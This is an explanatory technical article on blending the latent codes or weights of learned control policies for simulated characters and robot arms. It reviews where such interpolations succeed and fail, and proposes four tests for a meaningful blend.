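# Interpolating between learned behaviours to control AI agents, and where it fails

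## What does it mean to interpolate between learned behaviours?

Interpolating between learned behaviours means controlling an artificial agent, such as a robot or an animated character, by mixing the codes for two things it can already do. The hope is to get a whole range of behaviour from a few trained examples by varying a single number that sets the mix. For example, *PADL* (2023), by Juravsky, Guo and colleagues, describes a simulated human figure that acts on typed commands. Each command, such as walk or sprint, is turned into a code, which is a list of numbers, and the figure's controller moves the body according to the list it receives. The question is what the figure should do when the controller receives the list exactly halfway between those for walking and sprinting.

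It is hard to say exactly what lies halfway between walking and running, although jogging is the obvious answer. *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy* (Dewolf, Sylos-Labini and colleagues, 2020), a review of human gait, describes how the two differ in adults. A walker always has at least one foot on the ground, while a runner spends part of each stride in the air. A walker's centre of mass is lowest when it is moving forward fastest, as with an upside-down pendulum, while a runner's is lowest when it is moving forward slowest, as with a pogo stick. Speed has an obvious midpoint, but it is hard to say what the midpoint between these two patterns of movement would be. A fast walk and a slow run can also have the same speed, so somebody has to decide which property the halfway code should set to its midpoint.

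### Policies, codes and skills

The controller in this example is a policy, a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. At each time step, the policy receives the figure's current state and picks an action, and the simulator computes the resulting state, which becomes the next input. The policies discussed here also take a latent code z, a list of numbers that selects the behaviour. Such a policy is written π(a | s, z), the probability of action a given state s and code z. The latent space is the set of all possible codes.

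A skill is a behaviour that lasts many time steps and is selected by one latent code. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the policy with its code held constant, and adds that a skill should change the environment's state in a consistent way. A single walking code covers different movements, including left steps, right steps and recovery from a stumble.

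A subskill is one component of a skill that can in principle vary alone, such as the height of the steps in a walk. In *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent learning to operate a car's speed, steering and headlights. If one change to the code alters all three, the agent will struggle to switch on the lights while holding its speed and direction. They call such skills entangled. Skills are disentangled when each part of the code corresponds to a separate factor of behaviour.

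The endpoints are the two known behaviours, or their codes, that one interpolates between. A blend is the behaviour that an in-between code produces. How far to trust a blend depends on training coverage, meaning the codes and situations that occurred while the policy was learning. Two systems can use the same latent space and cover it very differently. In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated character on codes drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1. PADL's codes also lie on a sphere of radius 1, but its policy trained only on the codes of clips in a motion library. The policy may never have received anything like a code between those of two clips, even though that code is also on the sphere.

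### The linear and spherical formulas

The simplest way to mix two codes z₁ and z₂ is along a straight line:

z = (1 − λ)z₁ + λz₂

Here λ (lambda) is the dial. At λ = 0 the formula returns the first endpoint, at λ = 1 the second, and at λ = 0.5 the plain average. The alternative is to follow the arc of a circle, which needs the angle θ between the two codes:

z = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] z₁ + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] z₂

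This is spherical linear interpolation, or "slerp". Ken Shoemake introduced it in 1985 for animating rotations, and White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, proposed it for the latent spaces of image generators. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses it to find codes between those for a humanoid robot's skills. If both endpoints have the same length, every code on the arc has that length too.

Suppose walking has the code (1, 0) and sprinting the code (0, 1). Real codes are much longer, but two numbers are enough to show the geometry. These two codes are perpendicular, and each has length 1.

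| λ | Linear code | Its length | Spherical code | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.79 | (0.92, 0.38) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |

The linear midpoint lies inside the circle and has length 0.71. If the policy trained only on codes of length 1, its training included no inputs like this one. Like any neural network, the policy will still produce an output, but training never tested the actions it gives for such an input. The spherical midpoint points in the same direction and has length 1.

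Two codes drawn at random from a space of many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, show that for codes drawn from the usual bell-curve distribution, the linear midpoint is shorter than the endpoints by a factor of about 1/√2, or 0.71 again. White gives the example of codes with 100 numbers each. Nearly all have a length close to 10, while the midpoint of two of them has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the average for the model's codes. Both works are about images, but the calculation depends only on the codes, so it also holds when a policy receives them.

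The choice of formula matters more as the angle between the codes grows. For two codes of length 1, the linear midpoint has length cos(θ/2), which is 0.98 at 20 degrees, a negligible difference, but only 0.5 at 120 degrees. When the codes point in exactly opposite directions, the linear midpoint is zero and the spherical formula fails because no single shortest arc joins them. The shortened length can be corrected by rescaling every code to length 1 before the policy receives it, as Peng and colleagues do with the codes that a second, higher-level policy selects. After rescaling, the linear and spherical midpoints are the same code, and for other values of λ the two methods give slightly different points on the same arc.

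White warns that even points of the correct length may fall in "dead zones", regions of the latent space that training never filled in. Kilcher and colleagues object to the spherical formula because, when the angle between the endpoints is large, the arc is long and can pass through realistic images that have little to do with either endpoint.

Mixing codes is different from mixing outputs. Game developers have long mixed outputs by averaging the poses in two recorded animations. Unity's *Animation Blend Trees*, part of the manual for a game engine, advises doing this only with motions of similar nature and timing. A walk and a run, for example, blend well if the left foot lands at the same fraction of the cycle in both clips. A policy with an in-between code receives one code and produces one stream of actions, so there is no second motion to line up. *World Models as Native Latent Action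 Models* (2026) shows the difference in video. Blending the pixels of two clips superimposes a still arm on a moving one, while blending their latent codes gives a single arm that travels part of the way. However, no animator has checked the timing of the new motion, and whether the in-between code gives a usable gait depends on what the policy happened to learn about that region of the space.

### Extrapolating, switching and choosing at random

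Extrapolation means moving past one of the two endpoints. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) follows the usual convention, in which a coefficient between 0 and 1 is interpolation and one above 1 is extrapolation. A coefficient below 0 moves the code past the other endpoint. The bottom row of the table shows λ = 1.5, which someone might try in the hope of a faster sprint. The linear code grows to length 1.58, while the spherical code keeps its length but has started to point away from walking. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation applies only to codes. A code between walking and sprinting could still make the figure move more slowly than it walks, in which case interpolating the code has extrapolated the speed.

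Switching runs one skill and then another. *DIDI* (2024) calls this "skill stitching" and distinguishes it from skill interpolation. A figure that walks for five seconds and then sprints has to change gait without falling, but it doesn't have to jog in between. Switching raises its own questions about when a skill can start and when it should stop. In the options framework, a standard way to describe actions that last for many steps, an option consists of the states where it can begin, the policy it follows and the rule for when it stops (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Changing codes too often also causes problems, and Peng and colleagues warn of unnatural jitter when the code changes drastically from one time step to the next.

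Sweeping λ slowly from 0 to 1 during a single run combines switching with interpolation. This is a poor test of any particular blend, because at each moment the figure still has the posture and momentum produced by the previous codes. Testing λ = 0.5 requires holding λ at that value for a while, preferably from several starting positions.

An average over many runs cannot show that an agent is blending two behaviours, because choosing between them at random can produce the same average. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) uses what it calls a mixed policy, in which the agent draws one policy at random before acting and keeps it for the whole episode. Suppose the walk is 1.5 metres per second and the sprint is 7.5. An agent that picks between them with a fair coin toss will average 4.5 metres per second, the midpoint, over many episodes of equal duration, but it will never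 move at that speed.

### Four tests for a meaningful interpolation

Researchers call an interpolation "semantically meaningful" when the in-between results make sense to a person as in-between. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018) study networks that compress and rebuild images in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*. They concede that the idea is somewhat ill-defined, but ask that intermediate images look real and change smoothly in meaning from one endpoint to the other. An agent needs to meet a stricter standard, covered by four tests, because a person wants to use the interpolation to control something and the agent then has to act on the setting.

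1. The named quantity changes steadily. Someone must first name it, say average speed. As λ goes from 0 to 1, speed should climb from the walking value to the sprinting value without reversing or jumping.
2. The size of the change is predictable. In the simplest case speed is proportional to the dial, so that λ = 0.5 gives 4.5 metres per second. A curve will do too, provided that it is known in advance and holds from one run to the next. If the figure walks at 1.5 until λ = 0.9 and then shoots up to 7.5, it may pass the first test, but a tiny error in the setting produces a large error in speed.
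3. Other aspects stay fixed. If both endpoints head straight on, the blends should too. Aspects in which the endpoints differ, such as the swing of the arms, cannot all stay fixed, so whoever runs the test has to say beforehand which of them belong to the intended change.
4. The behaviour remains competent. The figure stays on its feet and still does its task, at every setting and not only at the two ends.

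The first two tests concern controllability, the degree to which changing a code changes the executed behaviour as intended. The third concerns selectivity, the degree to which an adjustment changes only the intended aspect. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) formalises a related property, "restrictiveness", which requires that changing one part of a code changes only that part's own factor. The fourth test is harder for an agent than the equivalent test is for an image generator, because an image generator decodes a code only once, while a policy's actions determine what it observes next. A slight lean at one step can grow over the following hundred until the figure is in a posture that never came up in training.

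Smooth-looking motion is the evidence people see most often, but it meets only part of this standard. A blend can move smoothly and still be indistinguishable from the walk, which means the dial did nothing. Smoothness across settings, where each small turn of the dial makes a small difference, is not enough either. Berthelot and colleagues show this with drawings of a single line at some angle. The correct interpolation rotates the line the short way round from its first angle to its second. One faulty version rotates it the long way. Each drawing is still a proper line and each step is small, but much of the path lies outside the range between the two angles. The equivalent for the figure would be a path from walking to sprinting that passes through a sideways shuffle, with every gait along the way fluent. That path would pass the fourth test but fail the first and third.

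Common training objectives do little to rule this out. Eysenbach and colleagues reward skills that a classifier can tell apart, and they point out that a slight difference in the states visited is enough to distinguish two skills. Peng and colleagues add a term that pushes similar codes towards similar actions and dissimilar codes towards dissimilar ones, which should favour gradual change. Neither objective includes speed, so neither requires speed to rise along the path from one code to another. If it does rise, that ordering came from the policy's training data or from chance.

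Acceptable behaviour at λ = 0 and λ = 1 also doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour at the settings between them. If we assume, fairly generously, that speed varies continuously with λ, then some setting gives 4.5 metres per second. But that setting need not be 0.5, and at intermediate settings the figure could exceed 7.5 metres per second or fall over. Even continuity is doubtful over a long run, because a tiny difference in how a foot lands can decide whether the figure falls. An airborne phase must also first appear at some gait between a walk and a sprint, and a library of walks and sprints may not contain that gait. Finally, averaging two competent behaviours can produce an incompetent one. For example, a figure can safely pass a post on the left or on the right, but the path midway between those two runs into the post.

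## What happens between two skills in a learned skill space?

Training produces an agent's latent codes. It also determines which codes the policy has experience with and which behaviours are next to each other in the skill space. Both affect the behaviour that a blend of two codes produces.

### How a policy gets its codes

A common method comes from Hausman, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Skill Embeddings for Transferable Robot Skills*. It uses three neural networks. An embedding network turns a skill's label into a code, the policy acts on the code, and an inference network tries to recover the code from what the policy did. Julian, Heiden and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling simulation-to-real transfer by learning composable robot skills*, applied the method to a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints. In their version, one training attempt goes as follows:

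1. The designers have already defined a set of skills, each with its own reward. The training program picks one, say pushing a box to the left.
2. The embedding network receives the skill's label and outputs a bell-curve distribution over codes, from which the program draws one code z.
3. The policy receives z and the robot's state at every time step, but never the label. It keeps the same z for the whole attempt.
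4. The inference network receives a short stretch of the resulting trajectory and estimates which z the policy had.
5. The policy earns the skill's ordinary reward, plus a bonus that grows with the probability the inference network gave to the correct code.

The reward at each time step is therefore

r̂ = r(s, a) + α log q(z | recent states) + β H[π(a | s, z)]

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and q is the probability that the inference network gives to the correct code. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so the last term favours a policy that keeps some variety in its actions. The constants α and β weight the two bonuses. A similar entropy bonus encourages the embedding network to spread each skill's codes widely.

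The α term makes skills distinguishable. If there are four possible codes and all of them produce the same movement, the inference network can do no better than chance, so it gives the correct code a probability of 1/4, whose logarithm is about −1.39. If each code produces its own recognisable movement, the probability approaches 1 and the logarithm approaches 0, so the policy gets more reward when the movements differ. Different labels don't guarantee different codes, though. Hausman and colleagues gave an agent four task labels, two of which stood for the same task, and the embedding network learned almost identical distributions of codes for those two.

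However, the policy can only earn this bonus on codes drawn during training. Suppose a code is a single number, and the codes for pushing left cluster around −1 and those for pushing up around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The midpoint, 0, is ten standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. Training will practically never draw it, so what the policy does there has no effect on its reward. The entropy bonus for the embedding network widens the clusters and narrows the gap, but only up to a point. The policy doesn't receive the label, so two skills that shared a code would also share a behaviour, and performance on at least one task would drop.

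Filling the gap wouldn't determine the order of the behaviours either. If someone swapped the codes for jogging and sprinting throughout training, an inference network could learn to recover the swapped codes just as well, and the bonus would be the same. Sprinting would then lie between walking and jogging. *Simulator Predictive Control* (2018) requires a skill space to have a wide spread of codes for each task and to make the code identifiable from the trajectory, but neither requirement concerns order.

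Two things make a jumbled layout less likely. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The inference network also outputs its estimate as a bell curve, so the penalty for mistaking one behaviour for another is smaller when their codes are close together. Neither guarantees an orderly layout, and experiments are needed to measure how much they help.

### Reaching and pushing with a robot arm

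Hausman and colleagues tested their skill space on a task that needed two skills at once. In simulation, they trained an arm to pull a block to a goal against a spring, and separately to bring a free block to a goal behind a short wall. The new task had both the spring and the wall. They froze the policy and trained a second network to choose codes for it, and the arm learned to pull the block round the wall and hold it at the goal.

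A version trained without the inference network learned this task more slowly at first but ended up about as good. Hausman and colleagues concluded that the task needed only a code between the two skills. They may be right, but the second network chose a code according to the current state and could change it along the way, so its success doesn't show that any single blend would work if held constant. The abstract of the conference version, *Learning an Embedding Space for Transferable Robot Skills* (Hausman 2018), also leaves this open, since it says the method can "interpolate and/or sequence" learned skills.

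The inference network clearly helped on a harder task, where the arm had to push a block round an L-shaped wall. One of the training tasks was lifting a block, and many of the successful lifts involved pushing the block against the side of its container to scoop it up. The second network found one of these lifts and used it to push the block along the wall. The inference network helped by making the learned behaviours more varied, which is different from putting them in order.

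Julian and colleagues ran a more direct test on a physical robot. They first trained a policy in simulation to bring the arm's gripper within 5 centimetres of each of eight goals, which formed the corners of a box-shaped volume in front of the robot. They used the average code for each goal as an endpoint. Without further training, they then gave the policy one endpoint for one second, codes on the straight line to another endpoint for the next second, and that other endpoint for a third. The gripper moved smoothly from the first goal to the second along a path it had never followed in training. They also chained four goals together to make the arm trace a U shape around its workspace.

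The gripper's position progressed from one goal towards the other, which is encouraging for the first of the four tests. But because this was a sweep, it is better evidence of a good transition than of a good blend at a fixed setting. The second test went less well. Julian and colleagues report that the code for reaching a point directly between two goals could lie much closer to one goal's code than to the other's. In that case, λ = 0.5 doesn't put the gripper halfway. A user could measure the curve and correct for it, but would have to do so for each pair of goals. On the third test, they do not report whether the rest of the arm's posture stayed within the range of the endpoints. The gripper's position doesn't settle this, because a seven-jointed arm can hold its gripper in one place with its elbow in many positions. The fourth test went fairly well. The arm moved between goals without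 collisions, although even the trained reaches were somewhat inaccurate on the real robot.

A further experiment suggests that interpolating between two skills' codes can miss codes that work better. Julian and colleagues trained two higher-level policies to reach a new point between the training goals. One could choose any code, while the other could choose only the eight average codes and interpolations between them. The unrestricted policy did significantly better.

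Pushing was much less successful. The four training goals were 15 centimetres up, down, left and right of a box's starting point on a table, as seen from above. For each blend, Julian and colleagues averaged the codes of two neighbouring goals and ran the policy on the real arm. The point exactly halfway between the "left" and "up" goals is 7.5 centimetres left and 7.5 centimetres up from the start, or about 10.6 centimetres away. In general the box moved somewhere between the two goals, but its distance and direction were hard to predict from them, and the behaviour was unreliable for half of the in-between goals they tried. Elsewhere they describe the direction as expected and only the distance as unpredictable. Four goals have only four neighbouring pairs, so "half" may mean as few as two cases.

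These blends fail the second test, and they fail the fourth for half the goals. The first test doesn't really apply, because Julian and colleagues tried only the midpoint, and one setting can't show a steady change.

Julian and colleagues give several explanations. The training objective places few constraints on the geometric relationships between codes, so nothing requires the average of two codes to produce the average of two pushes. They also found the embedding network unstable to train and hard to tune. Their simulator modelled friction poorly, which matters far more when a gripper slides a box across a table than when it moves through air. They also suspect that the policy relied too heavily on its code. If the code alone can replay a fixed movement, the policy is unlikely to learn to correct itself from what it observes. They offered this to explain the inaccurate reaches, but the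 problem would be worse in pushing, where a small error in contact can send the box off course.

It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed. The pushing blends ran on the physical robot, where either a badly arranged skill space or a badly simulated table could have produced the same unpredictable result. Running the same blends in simulation would have helped separate the two. Julian and colleagues instead used simulation to test switching between skills. A search program found sequences of the trained codes that could push the box anywhere in the area enclosed by the four goals and up to 20 centimetres outside it. Those plans didn't transfer reliably to the real arm either, which suggests that the simulator was at least part of the problem.

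### Covering the codes in between

An obvious remedy for untrained midpoints is to train on them. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, did this with a method known as DADS. There are no labels in DADS, and no designer defines the skills. At the start of each episode the program draws a code at random, and a network learns to predict the agent's next state s′ from its current state s and the code z. The policy's reward is

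r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ]

where q is the probability that the prediction network gave to what actually happened, and the zᵢ are other codes drawn at random. The reward is high when the agent's movement is easy to predict from its own code and hard to predict from the others. If the network gives the actual next state a probability of 0.8 under the right code and 0.1 on average under the rest, for example, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1. If all codes lead to the same movement, the reward is 0.

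Sharma and colleagues applied this to the "ant", a simulated four-legged body, using codes of two numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 during training. The possible codes form a square, and a straight line between any two points in a square stays inside it, so linear interpolation never produces a code outside the range the policy trained on. This avoids the shortened codes that linear interpolation produces on a sphere.

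The ant's heading varied smoothly across the square. Sharma and colleagues also interpolated from one corner to each of the other three, and the ant's path shifted step by step from one endpoint's path to the other's. Direction varied so clearly partly because they had restricted the prediction network to the ant's horizontal position. The reward then depended only on where the ant went, so different codes came to produce different paths. The researchers had therefore chosen which property interpolation would control, though they hadn't chosen any particular skill.

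The ant does well on the first test. Its results on the second are mixed. Repeated runs with the same code gave similar paths, much more so than with the skills of Eysenbach and colleagues, whose objective rewards only distinguishability. A higher-level controller could also steer the ant to a goal using DADS skills, but not using theirs. However, Sharma and colleagues give no formula relating the code to the heading, so a user would have to read the setting off a map. They do not report whether speed or gait stayed the same as the heading changed, so the third test remains open. On the fourth, they say that the ant rarely flipped over.

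Even in a smooth skill space, "halfway" between two skills can be ambiguous. If one code sends the ant north and another sends it south, east and west are equally good midpoints. Standing still is a third candidate if we average velocities instead of headings.

PADL, the language-controlled figure from the previous section, shows that blends can also work without this kind of coverage. Juravsky and colleagues had 131 motion clips, about nine minutes in total, with 265 captions. One network compresses each clip into a code of 128 numbers, and a second rebuilds the motion from that code. A third learns to give the clip's caption a similar code. The policy then trains against a discriminator, a network that takes a movement and a code and predicts whether the movement came from that code's clip. Movements from other clips count as mismatches, which strongly pushes the policy to keep the 131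 skills distinct.

Juravsky and colleagues used spherical interpolation between the codes of two typed commands. The figure travelled at intermediate speeds when they interpolated between "walk forward" and "sprint forward while swinging arms", and they plotted its average speed at a series of settings. Its walking height changed in a similar way between "walk forward" and "crouching walk forward". They report that not all pairs of commands give intuitive results in between, but they don't say how many pairs they tried, how many gave unintuitive results, or what the figure did in those cases.

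The two published pairs pass the first test, at least as examples, but they may be easy cases because both endpoints in each pair are ways of moving forward and differ mainly in one obvious quantity. The plot lets someone look up a speed for that one pair, which is a start on the second test, but it gives no rule that carries over to other pairs. The third test is open because the sprint command also mentions swinging arms, and Juravsky and colleagues do not report what the arms did at intermediate settings. They also do not report a rate of falls for the blends. Sometimes an endpoint is itself wrong. The command "right slash" produced a slash to the right, but "right slash with sword" produced one to the left, so a blend that starts from the second command starts from the wrong skill.

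*DIDI* keeps the earlier methods' requirement that a network recover the code from the behaviour, and adds a second kind of protection. A diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from recorded trajectories, pulls the policy's behaviour back towards those recordings. This should make bizarre movements less likely, at least for the codes that come up in training. The only evidence about blends is a single overhead picture of a simulated humanoid, whose interpolated skills move in directions between those of two endpoints. This passes the first test for one pair of skills, but there are no measurements for the other three tests.

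### Blending whole networks

The approaches described so far give different codes to a single policy. Researchers can also train a separate policy for each behaviour and blend the policies by mixing their weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.

*Agent Embeddings* is an early, small-scale attempt. The task was Cart-Pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 time steps. An agent that acts at random lasts 22 steps on average. The experimenters trained 74,000 small networks, some much better than others, and then trained a generative model to compress each network's 212 weights into a code of 32 numbers and rebuild the weights from it. The code describes a complete policy rather than serving as an input to one, so interpolating between two codes produces a new policy.

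The results depended heavily on the pair. An online summary of *Agent Embeddings* calls the three main patterns "slope", "valley" and "hill". In a slope, the blend's survival time lies between those of its endpoints and changes with λ. In a valley, the blend does far worse than either endpoint. One such blend swerved in the opposite direction to both endpoints and accelerated harder, so the pole soon fell. In a hill, the blend does far better than either endpoint. In the example given, one endpoint leaned left and the other leaned right, and the blend stayed balanced because it favoured neither side.

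The hill shows how two faults can cancel out, which is welcome if the aim is to find a better agent. It still fails as a dial, because survival time rises above both endpoints and then falls, which the first test rules out. The valley fails both the first and fourth tests. *Agent Embeddings* gives no count of each pattern, and reports only that there were "many cases" in which the blend did far worse or far better than both endpoints.

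Interpolation may not be the only cause of the valleys, because the generative model often rebuilt networks badly even without it. In the best group, the original networks survived for 184.9 steps on average, while new networks sampled from a model of that group survived for only 116.4. The method also scaled poorly. When the experimenters tried it on image classifiers that each had 21,840 weights and an accuracy above 95%, none of the generated networks got above 30%.

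Another option is to skip the code and average the two networks' weights directly. This usually needs some preparation, because the units inside a network can be in any order. Two networks can behave identically even if the first unit of one does the same job as the tenth unit of the other. Averaging them position by position then mixes unrelated parts.

Rocca, Andrews and Erleben (2025), in *Policy-space Interpolation for Physics-based Characters*, found a way round this for simulated human figures, and they measured how often the blends worked. They trained a walking policy first. When they trained each further policy, they added a penalty to its objective:

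penalty = w ‖θ − θ_ref‖²

Here θ is the list of weights in the new policy, θ_ref is the list for a related, already trained policy, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones, so each unit is likely to keep roughly the same function. For instance, the jogging policy started from the walking policy, and the running policy started from the jogging policy. Each blend is a weighted average of the finished policies, with coefficients that add up to 1.

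| Policies in the mix | Random blends tested | Valid blends |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, crouching, running | 100 | 100% |
| The same three, plus crawling and standing idle | 355 | 74.6% |
| Seven dances | 150 | 65.3% |

An upright motion counted as "valid" if the figure didn't fall, and a crawl if the figure ended up at least 2 metres from where it began. The percentages in the second and third rows also depend on how Rocca and colleagues chose the blends. They kept only those in which one policy had a coefficient above 0.8, two had more than 0.4 each, or three had more than 0.25 each, and for the dances they used only the first two kinds. Many of the blends were therefore slight variations on a single trained policy, which are the easy cases.

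Mixing two dances failed far more often than making a small change to one. Of the 150 dance blends, 100 mixed two dances, and 49 of those failed. The other 50 were variations on a single dance, and only about 3 of them can have failed, since there were 52 failures in all.

Crawling played a similar part in the second experiment. It was a major component in 27.6% of the blends, and 77.5% of the blends that included crawling failed. If both figures refer to the same blends, crawling was involved in about 76 of the 90 failures, and the other blends failed only about 5% of the time. Crawling could be changed slightly without failing, and the failures came mostly when it made up a large share of a blend with an upright skill.

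Rocca and colleagues explain this by the overlap between the states each policy encounters. Walking, crouching and running put the body in similar postures, so each policy can cope with most of the states the others lead to. A crawler's states are very different from a walker's. The dances are harder to explain, since all of them are upright. A dance that relies mostly on one foot appeared in most of the failures. The dancers also lacked a shared goal. The walking, crouching and running policies had all learned to head for a target, which Rocca and colleagues think kept their actions compatible.

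The 100 valid blends of walking, crouching and running are the best result here on the fourth test, but staying upright is a weak requirement. To compare the motions, Rocca and colleagues used a score for how different two motions are, in which lower means more alike. A larger share of one policy usually brought the blend closer to that policy's motion, which is fair evidence that the blends pass the first test. One exception was a mix of 60% crouching, 20% walking and 20% running, which scored 0.24 against crouching and 0.20 against running, so it was slightly more like a run than a crouch. Someone who asked for mostly crouching wouldn't expect that, and the second test is meant to catch such surprises. They didn't measure the third test, because a single score for the whole motion can't show which aspects changed.

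They also compared these blends with the older technique of running both policies and averaging their actions at each time step. The results looked the same, and the scores were very close for most neighbouring pairs. Averaging weights takes less computing when many policies are blended, but it doesn't seem to overcome the limits of averaging actions, since both methods need motions that are already alike. Averaging weights may need more than similar motions, because when Rocca and colleagues tried it with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, the blends produced no meaningful behaviour.

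Extrapolation failed quickly. With a coefficient of −0.02 on one of the other policies, the figure moved much as before, with no recognisable new pattern. At −0.1, the walking figure fell over. Extrapolating by averaging actions worked no better. Moving past the sprinting endpoint would therefore add very little speed before the controller broke down.

The transition from crouching to crawling on all fours shows a further problem. As Rocca and colleagues moved the dial from one to the other during a run, the figure tipped forward, lost its balance and then recovered as the all-fours policy took over. When they turned the dial back, the figure didn't retrace its path, because gravity had helped it down but now worked against it getting up. At the same setting, the figure could be in a different posture depending on which end the dial had come from, so a user couldn't predict what it would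 do there from the setting alone.

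## Does it help to make distance in the space match distance between behaviours?

Julian and colleagues partly blamed their unpredictable pushes on a training objective that barely constrained where the codes ended up. Some later methods require codes to be further apart the more their behaviours differ. If this holds everywhere, a small change in the code should make a small change in behaviour, and the halfway code should give a behaviour about equally different from both endpoints. But someone has to choose how to calculate the difference between two behaviours.

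### How an accurate autoencoder can still distort its codes

Many skill spaces come from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder g compresses a recorded movement x into a code, and the decoder f rebuilds the movement from it. Training reduces the average reconstruction error, ‖x − f(g(x))‖².

Lee (2023) points out in *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* that this error doesn't determine where the codes go. If we relabel every code by a continuous, reversible rule after encoding and undo the relabelling just before decoding, every movement comes out exactly as before, so the error is the same. Lee compares choosing where the codes go to drawing a flat map of the earth. The Mercator projection keeps angles but distorts areas, while the Gall-Peters projection keeps areas but distorts shapes.

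For example, suppose an arm can reach around a vase with a clearance of 10, 20 or 30 centimetres, and the codes for these reaches are 1, 2 and 3. Halfway between the outer two codes is 2, which gives 20 centimetres. If we cube the codes, they become 1, 8 and 27, and the halfway code is 14. Its cube root is 2.41, so the arm passes at about 24 centimetres. With one number per code, relabelling of this kind always keeps the behaviours in order. With two or more, it can also bend the space, and a straight line between two codes can then pass through behaviours that barely resemble either. Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023) likewise warn in *Geometric Autoencoders* that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data almost perfectly and still arrange the codes in a misleading way.

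The distortion can cause practical problems. In *MMP++* (2023), Lee trained autoencoders on example paths that led around obstacles to a goal. One layout had 15 examples in three groups, and a plain autoencoder placed some similar paths apart. Lee fitted three clusters to the codes and drew new codes from them, but the clusters mixed up the groups, and only 88.58% of the new paths avoided the obstacle. A penalty on distortion raised this to 99.90%. Fitting clusters directly to the paths' parameters, without an autoencoder, gave 97.52%, which was also better than using the distorted space.

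But the damage varied widely. In two other layouts, the plain autoencoder already succeeded 99.48% and 97.76% of the time, so the penalty could improve little. These tests also used codes drawn at random from clusters, so they are only indirect evidence about blends.

### Parameterized Diffusion Policies

A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of robot actions by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. If the training demonstrations include several strategies for one task, different starting noise can produce different strategies. But the noise is a poor way to control behaviour, because it contains a number for every part of every action in the sequence, and a small change to it can alter what the robot does unpredictably.

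Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noise to Control*, add a short code to select the strategy. They call the result a Parameterized Diffusion Policy, or PDP. Its training alternates between arranging the codes and teaching the policy to use them:

1. A trajectory encoder reads a whole demonstration and outputs a bell-curve distribution over codes. The centre of the curve serves as the demonstration's code. A decoder has to rebuild the demonstration from a code drawn from the distribution.
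2. The training program measures how different each pair of demonstrations is, and a "geometry loss" moves their codes until the distance between them is proportional to that difference.
3. The program adds noise to a demonstration's actions. A network called the denoiser learns to predict the noise from the noisy actions, the robot's observations and the demonstration's code. Errors at this step change only the denoiser, so they can't undo the arrangement of the codes.

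The difference in step 2 is calculated with dynamic time warping, a method for comparing two sequences that may run at different speeds. It compares a trace of each demonstration, such as the gripper's position at each moment. One reading in the first trace can match several in the second, but the two traces' first readings must match, as must their last, and the matches can't go backwards in time.

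Suppose one gripper moves along a line through the positions 0, 2 and 4 centimetres, while another pauses first and passes through 0, 0, 3 and 4. The method fills in a table with a row for each reading of the first trace and a column for each reading of the second. Each entry is the cheapest total cost of matching the traces up to that point:

entry = gap between the two readings + smallest of the entries above, to the left and diagonally above-left

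For the 2 and the 3, for example, the gap is 1 and the smallest of those neighbouring entries is 0, so the entry is 1. The full table is:

| First trace ↓ / second trace → | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom-right entry is the distance, 1. The best alignment matches the first trace's single 0 with both 0s in the second, so the pause adds nothing to the distance. It then matches the 2 with the 3, which adds 1, and the 4 with the 4, which adds 0. If the first gripper had waited at 4 so that both traces had four readings, comparing them moment by moment would have given 0 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

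Zhang and colleagues use a version with a smooth approximation to the minimum, so that gradients can pass through the calculation. (The distances depend only on fixed recordings, so the encoder could probably have learned from the ordinary version too.) The geometry loss is then

geometry loss = average over pairs of ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − κdᵢⱼ )²

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two traces and κ sets the scale. If κ is 0.1 and two traces are 20 apart, their codes should be 2 apart. If the codes are actually 5 apart, the pair adds a penalty of 9. The loss can't always reach zero. No four points on a flat surface are all the same distance from one another, for instance, so a code of two numbers can't exactly represent four equally different strategies.

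The denoiser also has to pay attention to the code. Small networks turn z into a scale γ and an offset β for each number h inside the denoiser, at several layers:

h ← γ(z) h + β(z)

If h is 2, a scale of 3 and an offset of −1 change it to 5. The code can therefore alter the whole calculation. When Zhang and colleagues instead appended the code to the denoiser's input, success on a cup-lifting task fell from 82.5% to 25.0%, and on a drawer-closing task from 100% to 82.5%. Both versions used the same kind of orderly space, so a good arrangement of codes isn't enough to give control.

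PDP also does not train directly on the codes between demonstrations. Its geometry loss applies to pairs of demonstrations, and its denoiser trains on the codes of demonstrations. The demonstrations form compact, well-separated clusters, so PDP relies on the denoiser to generalise across the gaps. Lee's penalty in *MMP++*, by contrast, measures distortion at codes on the lines between training examples, and up to 20% beyond either end.

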